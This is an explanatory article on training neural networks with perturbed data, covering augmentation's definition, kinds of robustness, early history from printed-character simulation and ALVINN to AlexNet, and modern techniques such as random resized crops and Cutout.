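# Training neural networks on perturbed data: how data augmentation improves robustness, and where it fails

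## What is training on perturbed data, and what is it meant to achieve?

Data augmentation means training a neural network on altered copies of its training data. A program changes an example in a way that should not affect the correct label, such as mirroring a photograph, stretching it or adding noise, and gives the network the result with that label. Each such change is called a perturbation. Engineers have trained networks this way since about 1990, partly because labelled data are scarce and partly because the inputs a network receives in use rarely look quite like those in its dataset. In Bayesian statistics, the term has an unrelated meaning, which is adding auxiliary variables to help with a calculation (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019, *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*).

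### Training, and how it goes wrong

A network is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters, often millions of them. Training needs a set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with their correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the network's output for an input is from the label, and training lowers the average

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

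in many small steps. At each step the program picks a random handful of examples (a batch), works out which small change to $\theta$ would reduce their loss, and makes it.

But the engineer wants right answers on new inputs, and a large network can reduce its training loss to almost zero while doing no better than chance on them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that the labels no longer had any relation to the images. A network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give.

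Overfitting is the milder, more common form of this, in which the network fits accidents of the training data and performs worse on new data as a result. When trained with the true labels, the same network classified every training image correctly, but only 85.75% of the test images. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on randomly cropped copies, test accuracy rose to 89.31% and training accuracy stayed at 100%, so the gap between them narrowed but did not close. Regularisation means favouring simpler or smoother solutions to narrow this gap, and augmentation is one form of it.

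The usual check for overfitting is to test a network on examples held back from training. This can reveal that the network has memorised its training images, but not that it relies on a coincidence the held-back examples share. Suppose somebody photographed every cup in a dataset on the same kitchen table. A network that uses the table to recognise cups will do well on the held-back images but fail on a cup on a desk. The table is a shortcut, and the move from kitchen to desk is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on sunny-day images that then has to work in rain.

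Real test sets have this problem too. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 78 ordinary classifiers on ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark of the time, and on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of its test set with newly collected images. Every model did worse on the new images, although people score about the same on both sets.

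Engineers need to split a dataset into training and test sets before perturbing it. Otherwise, altered copies of the training images land in the test set, making it a worse measure of how the network handles new images. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that in the worst case the test set consists mostly of variants of images the network has already trained on.

### The definition

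Augmentation changes the quantity that training lowers. The engineer chooses a set of perturbations and a probability distribution $Q$ over them; for instance, mirror the image half the time, and rotate it by a random angle of up to ten degrees. The loss on $(x, y)$ then gives way to the average loss on $(t(x), y)$ over perturbations $t$ drawn from $Q$:

$$R_{\text{aug}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

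This is the formula of Chen and colleagues in slightly different notation. Their theory requires reversible transformations, such as rotations, that leave the distribution of the data roughly unchanged, and they treat adding noise as a different kind of method, based on smoothing. The formula covers both. $Q$ contains all the engineer's choices, including the augmentation strength, which is how far the perturbed inputs may depart from the originals.

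*Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) describes the ordinary average loss as taken over $n$ isolated points, and the augmented average as spreading each point into a small cloud of altered inputs that share its label.

Hardly anyone computes the inner average. Instead, at each step the program draws a batch, applies a new random perturbation to every example in it, and trains on the results, which makes the step correct on average. The network keeps receiving new inputs, although the dataset on disk does not grow. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes a common recipe for CIFAR-10 that pads each 32-by-32 image with four pixels of zeros on every side and cuts a random 32-by-32 window out of the result. There are 81 possible windows, and mirroring doubles this to 162 versions of each photograph, or about eight million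 for the whole training set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states that the model never sees exactly the same data point twice. The idea is right but slightly exaggerated for a recipe this small, since most photographs will repeat a version within a few dozen passes.

It matters a good deal that each image gets a new random perturbation every time it is used in training. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) studied 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and compared this normal procedure with a static one, which perturbs each image once and trains on the fixed results. For almost every augmentation, the network trained on the static set scored lower than one trained without augmentation. The few exceptions, all versions of cropping, gained less than the margin of error.

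A fixed set can still help if it holds several versions of each image. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, found that replacing each original with one altered copy hurt performance, while a few copies of each brought most of the benefit. People with very little data often build fixed sets of this kind. *Attention-based Pin Site Image Classification in Orthopaedic Patients with External Fixators* (2026) expands 666 photographs of the skin around surgical pins to 3,348 with eight perturbations, including flips, shears and blanked-out squares.

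### One photograph of a cup

Take a single photograph, 200 pixels wide, of a cup with its handle on the right. The label is "cup". Four perturbations give four more training examples:

- Mirrored, the handle is on the left. The network learns to ignore which way the cup faces.
- Stretched sideways by a tenth, the cup is squatter. Exact proportions stop being a reliable cue, which helps with fatter cups and with slightly different camera angles.
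- With a little random noise on every pixel, the outline survives and the fine grain does not. A network that had latched on to the grain of one camera's sensor has to find something else.
- Darkened by a third, the picture keeps its shapes and loses its overall brightness as a clue.

Each change encourages invariance, meaning that the network's output stays the same when the input changes in that way. In practice a program would combine the changes at random, so the network might see a dark, mirrored cup on one pass through the data and a noisy, stretched one on the next. No combination of these changes will produce a different cup, the back of this one, or a desk in place of the kitchen table.

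Each item on the list is a person's claim about cups. The mirror image is a good training example only because somebody knows that a cup's handle can be on either side.

### When the label has to change

A perturbation is label-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a half-turn is not label-preserving for digits, and keeping the old label trains the network on a wrong answer. Lee, Hwang and Shin (2019), in *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations*, measured this effect with a linear classifier on raw pixel values. Its error rate was 0.2% on upright 6s and 9s. The error rose to 13% when they added copies turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees with the original labels, and fell to 1.1% when the labels recorded the rotation as well as the digit ("6, turned 180 degrees").

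Whether a perturbation preserves the label depends on the task and the augmentation strength, and can rarely be judged from the type of operation alone. For a dataset of photographed house numbers, *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) leaves out rotations because a rotated 6 can look like a 9. It also leaves out sideways shifts, because an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame looks like a 3, although a shift of two pixels would have been harmless.

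Whether the cup's label stays correct also depends on the task. If the label is the side the handle is on, mirroring changes the correct answer from "right" to "left", and the program must update the label. If the label is a box around the cup that runs from pixel 120 to pixel 180, the mirrored box runs from 20 to 80, and after the stretch from 22 to 88. In the formula, this means replacing $y_i$ with a corrected label that depends on $t$. The correction here is simple arithmetic, and the example can still be used for training.

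Some methods change the label on purpose. *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) describes mixup, which blends two random training examples and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture made of 70% cup and 30% bowl gets the label 0.7 cup, 0.3 bowl. *Efficient Augmentation via Data Subsampling* (2018) mentions the more drastic option of cutting the object out of the picture and changing the label to "background". Such schemes need extra information about each image and are hard to check, and most augmentation uses only perturbations that leave the label unchanged.

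### Four aims

People say that augmentation makes a network "more robust". The phrase can refer to any of four results, each with its own test:

1. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test data from the same source as the training data. An improvement here means less overfitting in the ordinary sense.
2. Corruption robustness is how well accuracy holds up under noise, blur, fog effects, compression and similar damage. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, give the standard definition, $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$: the chance of a right answer, averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions.
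3. Robustness to natural shift is how well accuracy holds up on newly collected data. Taori and colleagues reserve the word "natural" for test sets of unmodified images, such as ImageNetV2 or frames from real video.
4. Resistance to adversarial examples is accuracy on inputs that somebody has altered on purpose, usually slightly, to make the model fail. A typical rule lets the attacker move every pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255.

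Corruption robustness measures a network's average performance on inputs damaged in ways that don't depend on the network. Resistance to attack is a worst-case measure, because an attacker searches for a change that makes the network fail. A network can therefore do very well on average and still fail nearly every time someone attacks it.

A model that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another. The best evidence on natural shift comes from Taori and colleagues, who collected 204 ImageNet models, 86 of them designed or trained to be robust. A model that scores 90% on the old test set and 76% on the new one is more accurate on both than a model that scores 80% and 75%, but its accuracy also drops far more. Because these two comparisons can disagree about which model is more robust, they measured how much better each model did on the new data than its accuracy on the old test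 set would predict. By that measure, robustness on ImageNetV2 was only weakly correlated with robustness to corruptions (0.24) and essentially uncorrelated with robustness to adversarial attack (−0.05). The models date from 2020 or earlier, so the result applies to the techniques of that time.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) found a more encouraging result for models that label every pixel of a street scene. Scores under artificial corruptions correlated with scores on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night (0.759). The correlation was strong for snow (0.867) but weak for fog (0.349) and between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes (0.270). Part of the disagreement probably comes from the method, because the paper correlates raw scores, and a generally better model tends to do better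 on both tests. Real snow also resembles simulated snow much more than a newly gathered set of photographs resembles any corruption a program applies.

Resistance to attack is even less closely tied to the other kinds of robustness. *Adversarial training*, which trains the network on attacks against itself, can make the network worse under distribution shift, though *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) also finds regimes in which adversarial perturbations help. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) argues that augmentation in general does not necessarily lower the risk from attacks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) notes that a feature which a tiny adversarial change can destroy may still hold up under blur or compression, and it tests the two separately. Siedel and colleagues found that on RobustBench,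 a public leaderboard, all the top models against attacks used artificially generated images, while the top models against corruptions used only rule-based perturbations.

### What augmentation is not

Geiping and colleagues compared augmentation with collecting more data. They trained a network with augmentation on a given number of images, then estimated how many extra real images an unaugmented network would need to reach the same accuracy. With 50,000 small photographs, a varied mix of colour and geometric changes was worth about 100,000 more, but that advantage faded quickly as real data accumulated. Mirroring alone was worth less at its peak but, by their fitted curves, kept helping up to about 350,000 images. On corrupted test images, strong augmentation helped more than any number of extra clean photographs from the same source. Augmentation can therefore show the network conditions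 that nobody photographed, although it cannot replace photographs of new objects.

Here, "augmentation" means only making altered copies of real data, though many authors also count generated images. Generated data come from a model that has learned what the data look like and produces new examples, such as a picture of a cup that never existed. A perturbed photograph is a real one changed by a fixed rule with known effects, whereas the quality of a generated image depends on the generator. Siedel and colleagues describe a remaining gap in quality and appearance between generated and real images.

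Dropout, another common defence against overfitting, randomly switches off some of the network's neurons for each batch, so that no neuron can rely too heavily on the others. It requires no knowledge of the subject, so it can't teach the network that a mirrored cup is still a cup. Neither dropout nor training on perturbed data is a safe default. Opperman and colleagues compared regularisation techniques on ten datasets and found that the benefit depended on the dataset, and that in many cases the technique made results worse.

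Some systems also perturb inputs after training. They give the network several altered copies of a test image and average its predictions. The CIFAR-10 experiments in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* average over an image and its mirror image, and over 25 or all 81 of the possible crops. This doesn't change the network's parameters, but it multiplies the computation for each prediction by the number of copies. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), practitioners usually apply random perturbations only during training, so that the same image always gets the same prediction.

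## How did early researchers come to train networks on distorted images?

Engineers began training networks on distorted images around 1990, in work on reading text and steering vehicles. In both fields, people could describe fairly exactly how one input would differ from the next. Wong, Gatt and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Understanding data augmentation for classification* that the idea may go back to a model of printing faults that Henry Baird of AT&T Bell Laboratories developed.

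### Simulated printing faults

Printing and scanning distort letters. Ink spreads, the page lies crooked, and the scanner turns every shade of grey into black or white. To build a program that reads a new alphabet, researchers would normally have to collect and label examples of each symbol with many kinds of damage. Baird (1990), in *Anatomy of a Page Reader*, described a program that instead took one or more sample images of a symbol and generated as many distorted versions as the user wanted, with random amounts of blur, skew, stretching and jitter. Other settings controlled the scanning resolution, the threshold between black and white, and the height of the letter above the line. The user knew the distribution of every defect, so the scheme already fits the modern definition of augmentation, with $Q$ chosen to imitate a printer and a scanner.

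Training on distorted images mainly saved labour. One person built a classifier for two Tibetan fonts, each with over 400 symbols, in less than two weeks, starting from a single image of each symbol. The most tedious part was labelling those images. For a font that already came with labels, the whole job took less than a day. Baird reported 95% accuracy on a Tibetan alphabet of 438 symbols, using shape-finding routines that had been picked by trial and error on the Roman alphabet.

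This classifier looked for edges, holes and arcs and combined them using Bayesian statistics, not a neural network. The same laboratory was also trying neural networks, and early experiments suggested that they would handle damaged images better.

### ALVINN and the ditch

ALVINN was a neural network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. It was tiny by today's standards, with an input image of 30 by 32 pixels, five hidden neurons, and 30 output neurons for steering directions from "sharp left" to "sharp right".

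The network's first training set consisted of 1,200 artificial road scenes, which took a computer about six hours to generate. The network learned to drive a 400-metre path through the campus woods at 3.5 miles per hour. But Pomerleau reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) that it often drove poorly where the real road differed from the artificial ones. For example, when the artificial roads curved less than the test road, the network had trouble with sharp bends.

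The replacement was to train the network on a person's driving, with the camera image as input and the person's steering as the label. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) identified two problems with this. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training data would contain no examples of returning there after drifting off. And a long straight stretch would produce so many near-identical images that the network would lose its ability to steer through curves.

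Distorted copies addressed both. From each camera image the program made 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. The position of the camera above the road was known, so perspective geometry gave the new view precisely. (The 1991 paper describes a simpler version with sideways shifts only, seven to each side in steps of 0.25 metres. Pixels near the bottom of the picture, which show the nearby road, moved further than those at the top.)

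The old steering direction would have been wrong for these copies, so the program computed a new one, on the assumption that the van should still head for the same point a fixed distance ahead. Suppose that point was 10 metres straight ahead and a copy put the van one metre too far to the right. The new steering direction would then be about 6 degrees to the left.

The 15 images went into a store of 200 training examples, where each replaced an old example that had a similar steering direction. On a straight road, new straight-ahead examples therefore replaced old straight-ahead examples, and the examples of curves stayed. The program then adjusted the network once on all 200 examples and took the next camera image. After about 50 rounds, or five minutes of a person driving at 4 miles per hour, ALVINN could steer the van at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. It learned to drive on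 a dirt track, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway this way, with a separate network for each.

Pomerleau gives no results for a network trained without the shifted copies, so their contribution is unknown. The argument for using them is still strong, because the recordings contained hardly any examples of recovery and the copies supplied those examples.

One dirt road showed the limits of the method. Its edges were hard to make out, but a distinct ditch ran along its right side. The network learned to drive the road in that direction without trouble. In the other direction, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side. Pomerleau examined the hidden neurons and found that they responded strongly to the position of the ditch and only weakly to the road itself.

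The ditch was a shortcut, like the kitchen table under the cups. Shifting and rotating the images could not remove this shortcut, because the ditch stayed on the same side of the road in every copy. Mirrored copies with mirrored steering would have put the ditch on the left half the time, but ALVINN's training did not include them. Pomerleau concluded that a network needs to be trained on a wide enough variety of situations, since it tends to rely on any feature that consistently goes with the right answer.

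### Noise and pen strokes

Other researchers added random numbers to their inputs, without trying to imitate a particular camera or printer. According to *Navigating Noise* (2023), Sietsma and Dow showed in 1991 that networks benefit from Gaussian noise on their inputs, meaning random numbers drawn from a bell curve. *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (2023) cites earlier experiments by Plaut and colleagues in 1986 and by Sietsma and Dow in 1988.

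In *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, Reed and Marks (1999) explain that training with noisy inputs helps because "the noise blurs the data". Since the noise changes on every pass, the network cannot simply memorise an example and has to give roughly the same answer for similar inputs. This helps because most functions people want a network to learn are smooth. In 1995 Bishop worked out mathematically how this kind of noise relates to regularisation.

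Like dropout, noise gives a network almost no knowledge of the subject. A leaning 7 differs from an upright 7 by a large, coordinated change in many pixels, which independent noise on each pixel will almost never produce. Someone who wants a network to recognize leaning 7s therefore has to slant the digits in the training images.

Apple's engineers used distorted characters to train the handwriting recognizer for the Newton MessagePad, a handheld computer that read hand-printed English. The Newton recorded the path of the pen as a list of coordinates. In *Effective Training of a Neural Network Character Classifier for Word Recognition* (1996), Yaeger, Lyon and Webb distorted this path before the program turned it into an image, a method they called stroke warping. Each time the network trained on a character, the program applied small random amounts of skew, rotation and stretching, including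 stretching that varied across the character. They did this so that the network would recognize a character regardless of its rotation or its aspect ratio, the proportion of width to height.

The researchers chose the amount of each distortion by cross-validation, training with different settings and comparing the results on examples held back from training. They also looked at samples to check that the warped letters stayed within the natural range of handwriting. Using both checks is still a sensible way to set augmentation strength, because neither is enough alone. Warped letters can look natural without improving the network, and the setting that gives the best results on held-back examples from a few writers may not suit others.

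Warping also helped with rare characters. The program skipped some examples of common characters and repeated examples of rare ones, warping each repeat differently. For a character with relative frequency $F$, where 1 is the average, the program used each example about $(a/F)^b$ times per pass. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$, both within the usual range, each example of a character ten times rarer than average would appear about 3.6 times per pass instead of once.

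Yaeger and colleagues also considered tangent prop, a 1992 method that builds such invariances directly into the training procedure, but thought warping was much easier to implement. Their results are hard to use as evidence for warping because they don't report its effect separately. They say that nearly all their training techniques, including warping, slightly lowered accuracy on single characters but greatly raised it on whole words. The Newton found words by searching through combinations of possible characters, so making its second guesses plausible could help more than making its first guesses slightly better.

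### LeNet-5 and the 540,000 distorted digits

The first careful comparisons of networks trained with and without distorted images used handwritten digits. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) introduced MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images that became the standard benchmark for the next decade. LeCun's group assembled it from two US government collections, one written by Census Bureau employees and one by high-school students. The government had intended the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing, but the employees' digits were much cleaner, so the group mixed both sources into both sets. This made the benchmark fairer, but it also removed a distribution shift between the training and test sets, so MNIST scores mainly measure clean accuracy.

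Their best-known network, LeNet-5, was a convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detectors at every position in the image. When they trained it on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, the results suggested that still more data would help. They had no more, so they made 540,000 distorted copies and added them to the 60,000 originals. The distortions were random combinations of:

- shifts, horizontal and vertical;
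- scaling;
- squeezing, which compresses a digit sideways while stretching it upwards, or the reverse;
- horizontal shearing, which makes it lean.

All of these distortions are affine, meaning that they keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Training still lasted 20 passes of 60,000 images, so each of the 600,000 images was used only twice. Test error fell from 0.95% to 0.8%.

That is about 15 fewer mistakes in 10,000. LeCun and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their error rates at about 0.1%, roughly what chance alone would give on a test set of this size, so the LeNet-5 result is weak evidence by itself. But they also tried the distortions on four fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

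| Network | Error without distortion | Error with distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% | 0.8% |
| One hidden layer, 300 neurons | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Two hidden layers, 300 and 100 neurons | 3.05% | 2.50% |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 and 150 neurons | 2.95% | 2.45% |

The other four gains are well above the uncertainty. In all five cases, the distortions removed about 16% to 23% of the errors. This pattern is more consistent than suggested by the text, which describes the gains for the networks with one hidden layer as "only marginal".

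Some of these networks improved more from straightened digits than from distorted copies. A program removed the lean from every digit before the network received it, both in training and in use. This cut the error of the 300-neuron network from 4.7% to 1.6%, a far bigger improvement than the distorted copies gave. If a program can reliably undo a kind of variation, there is little reason to train a network to ignore it. However, most differences between two people's handwriting are harder to measure and undo than lean.

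The same paper also used the distorted digits for boosting, which trains a second network on examples, half of which the first gets wrong, and a third on examples where the first two give different answers. A network with an error rate near 1% makes too few mistakes on 60,000 images to fill the second network's training set. The distorted copies supplied enough additional mistakes, and the three networks together reached an error rate of 0.7%, the best result in the paper.

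### Elastic warping

Affine distortions tilt or stretch a whole digit uniformly. A real hand wobbles, so one part of a stroke bends while another stays put. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wanted to imitate this wobble, which they described as "uncontrolled oscillations of the hand muscles, dampened by inertia".

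Simard and colleagues wrote when neural networks were out of fashion. In 2000, the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had pointed out that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was negatively correlated with its acceptance. Simard and colleagues argued for distortion on practical grounds. It is easy to write a program that bends a digit plausibly, but it can be arbitrarily hard to write one that recognises the digit however it is bent. The engineer should therefore write the distortion program and use a learning algorithm to train a network to recognise the distorted digits. The resulting invariance is stored in the network's parameters, so it requires no extra computation when the network is in use.

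Their method, elastic warping, has four steps:

1. For every pixel, draw two random numbers between −1 and +1, one for a horizontal displacement and one for a vertical displacement. At this point neighbouring pixels would move in unrelated directions, and the digit would dissolve into specks.
2. Smooth both sets of numbers with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each number by a weighted average of its surroundings. The width of the filter, $\sigma$, decides how far the averaging reaches. Neighbouring pixels now move in similar directions.
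3. Multiply the smoothed displacements by a constant $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the warp.
4. For each pixel of the new image, follow its displacement to a place in the old image and copy the grey level found there.

A very small $\sigma$ scrambles the image, while a very large one moves all the pixels together, so the digit only shifts. With values in between, the digit looks as if it were drawn on rubber. The best values for images of 29 by 29 pixels were $\sigma = 4$ and $\alpha = 34$. Smoothing averages the random numbers, which mostly cancel, so at $\sigma = 4$ the smoothed values have a typical size of about 0.04. Multiplying them by an $\alpha$ of 34 moves a typical pixel by a little over one pixel in each direction.

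The fourth step needs some arithmetic, because a displacement rarely ends exactly on a pixel. In the example that Simard and colleagues give, a pixel at position (0, 0) has a displacement of 1.75 to the right and 0.5 down. That place lies between four pixels of the old image. The upper two have grey levels 3 and 7, and the lower two have 5 and 9. The target is three quarters of the way from left to right, so the program first interpolates along each row:

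$$3 + 0.75 \times (7 - 3) = 6, \qquad 5 + 0.75 \times (9 - 5) = 8$$

It is also halfway between the rows, so the new grey level is halfway between 6 and 8, which is 7. This is bilinear interpolation. Places outside the old image count as background.

The group trained on 50,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images and used the other 10,000 to choose settings. They compared a fully connected network of 800 hidden neurons with a simple convolutional one. They also tried two loss functions, mean squared error and cross-entropy, which is based on the probability that the network gives to the right answer.

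| Network | Loss function | Distortion | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Cross-entropy | None | 1.6% |
| Fully connected | Cross-entropy | Affine | 1.1% |
| Fully connected | Mean squared error | Elastic | 0.9% |
| Fully connected | Cross-entropy | Elastic | 0.7% |
| Convolutional | Cross-entropy | Affine | 0.6% |
| Convolutional | Cross-entropy | Elastic | 0.4% |

Training with elastic distortion instead of none cut the fully connected network's errors by more than half. Switching from affine to elastic distortion lowered the convolutional network's error from 0.6% to 0.4%, the lowest anyone had reported on MNIST. The difference is only 20 digits in 10,000, but the same switch helped the fully connected network by twice as much, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The choice of network still mattered, since the convolutional one did better with each kind of distortion.

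In the paper, a field smoothed with $\sigma = 4$ worked best, although a caption describes it as having "too much variability" and describes one with $\sigma = 8$ as matching the properties of the hand. The most useful distortion was apparently slightly more variable than the most realistic one.

Wong and colleagues found that displacements of 8 pixels or more occasionally made MNIST digits hard for a person to read, because a kink ruined the shape or an essential part left the frame. They settled on 1.2 pixels, with much heavier smoothing. They also started from 500 real digits per class and added either more real digits or the same number of warped copies. The warped copies never gave a better result than the real digits.

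### Bigger networks

Elastic warping let researchers test whether convolutional networks and other refinements were necessary. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained much larger versions of plain fully connected networks on digits that a program distorted anew before every pass through the data. The program used elastic warps slightly smoother than those of 2003, scaling by up to 15–20%, and rotation or shearing by up to 15 degrees, or 7.5 degrees for 1s and 7s, which are easy to confuse with each other. Because the network trained only on distorted images, the group could use the undistorted training set to choose between versions of the network, without setting any digits aside.

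The best network had five hidden layers and 12.1 million parameters, about 200 for every training image. It got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, an error of 0.35%, although by the usual reasoning of the time a network that large should have overfitted badly. Its second guess was right for 30 of those 35. In the series from 1.3 to 12.1 million parameters, the error fell steadily from 0.49% to 0.35%, though a network with nine thinner layers and 8.9 million parameters had an error of 0.44%. Cireşan and colleagues attributed the absence of overfitting to the constant distortion, which gave the network a "virtually infinite supply of training examples".

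They called the result significantly better than the previous records of 0.39% and 0.40%, but the difference is only four or five digits, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment is interesting because a network with no built-in knowledge of images matched convolutional networks. Training took 114.5 hours on a graphics card that ran the training steps about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed roughly half a year. Since every network in the comparison trained on distorted digits, the experiment doesn't show how much of the result came from the distortions and how much from the network's size. The following year, the same group reported 0.31% with a committee of such networks in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011).

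By 2012 the best error rate on MNIST digits was below 0.3%, close to human performance, leaving little room for improvement. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton applied the same approach to photographs in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Their network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They considered even their 1.2 million training images too few. Each label supplies about 10 bits of information, so all the labels together supply about 12 million bits, or one bit for every five parameters.

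Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's first perturbation was cropping. They reduced every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, and each time the network trained on one, they cut out a random 224 by 224 window and mirrored it half the time. By their count, this multiplied the training set by 2,048, based on 32 positions in each direction (there are actually 33) and two mirror versions. The resulting examples are highly interdependent, as they noted, so 2,048 crops of one photograph are much less useful than 2,048 different photographs. But without the crops, they wrote, the network overfitted substantially, and they would have had to use a much smaller one. Later networks mostly use a stronger version, which varies the size and shape of the window as well as its position.

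When testing the network, they took the four corner windows and the central one, added a mirrored copy of each, and averaged the ten predictions. The published error rates therefore include some benefit from perturbing the test images as well.

The second perturbation changed the colours. Red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together, because brighter light raises all three. Krizhevsky and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the three directions $p_1, p_2, p_3$ in which the colours of ImageNet pixels vary independently, and the amount of variation $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_3$ along each. To every pixel of a training image they then added the same colour shift,

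$$\alpha_1\lambda_1 p_1 + \alpha_2\lambda_2 p_2 + \alpha_3\lambda_3 p_3,$$

where each $\alpha_i$ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, drawn afresh each time the program used the image. Most of the shift therefore goes in the direction in which real photographs vary most, so the picture looks as though somebody had taken it in slightly different light. This lowered the top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first answer is wrong, by over one percentage point. The final figure was 37.5% on the 2010 version of the ImageNet competition.

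Neither perturbation slowed training, because the computer's main processor prepared the altered images for the next batch while the graphics cards processed the current one. A variant of the network won the 2012 competition. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Dropout, graphics cards and the size of the network all contributed to that margin, and the paper doesn't report how much of it came from the crops.

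## How are images perturbed in training today?

Most published recipes for training an image classifier now combine random crops of varying size and shape, mirroring, a few randomly chosen changes to colour and geometry, and either erasing part of an image or mixing two images. Researchers developed these techniques between 2013 and 2019, building on the crops, mirroring and colour shifts used to train AlexNet.

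### Random crops

AlexNet's training crops all came from a central square of each photograph. Howard (2013), in *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification*, estimated that this threw away roughly 30% of the pixels. In one photograph of a cat, no crop could show the tail or both ears. Howard instead scaled the shorter side to 256 pixels and took the 224 by 224 crop from anywhere in the resulting rectangle. He also changed the contrast, brightness and colour of each training image in a random order, by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, where 1 leaves the image unchanged.

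For a single network, the top-5 error fell from 18.2% to 15.9%, but most of the improvement came from perturbing the test images in more ways. Howard averaged 90 predictions per test image, while AlexNet's designers averaged ten. With ten, Howard's error was 17.4%, so the new training images account for only about 0.8 of the 2.3 percentage points.

The crop that became standard dates from the following year. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, described it in their paper on the Inception network, which won that year's ImageNet competition. People call it the random resized crop or Inception crop, and it has three steps:

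1. Draw the share $s$ of the image area that the crop will cover, with every value between 8% and 100% equally likely.
2. Draw an aspect ratio $r$ between 3/4 and 4/3.
3. Put the rectangle in a random place, cut it out, and resize it to 224 by 224 pixels.

If the program draws an area fraction $s$ and an aspect ratio $r$, the crop from an image of width $W$ and height $H$ has width $\sqrt{sWHr}$ and height $\sqrt{sWH/r}$. For example, with a 500 by 400 pixel image, an area of 8% and a ratio of 4/3, the crop covers 16,000 pixels. It is $\sqrt{16{,}000 \times 4/3} \approx 146$ pixels wide and $\sqrt{16{,}000 \div 4/3} \approx 110$ pixels high. Resizing it to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies the width by 1.53 and the height by 2.04, which makes every object a third taller relative to its width. A ratio of 3/4 would make objects a third wider relative to their height.

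Some draws produce a crop that does not fit inside the image. For example, a crop with the image's full area and an aspect ratio of 4/3 would be 516 pixels wide, which is wider than this image. In that case, the version in PyTorch, a widely used software library, draws again, and takes a central crop if ten attempts fail.

A cup can therefore fill the frame on one pass through the data and take up a small corner of it on the next. A crop covering 8% of the image's area may contain only the handle, or only the table, and still be labeled "cup". On average, objects also look larger in these crops than in test images, and this mismatch causes problems of its own.

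Szegedy and colleagues published no measurements for this crop. They had changed their sampling methods repeatedly in the months before the competition, and wrote that it was hard to say which method worked best. They tested this one after the competition and found that it worked very well. Its settings are still the usual defaults twelve years later.

### Erasing and mixing

Cropping removes the edges of a picture. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) introduced Cutout, which removes a square from anywhere in the picture. The program picks a random pixel as the centre, sets the pixels in a square around it to zero, and leaves the label unchanged. If the square hides a cup's handle, the network has to recognise the cup from the rest of it.

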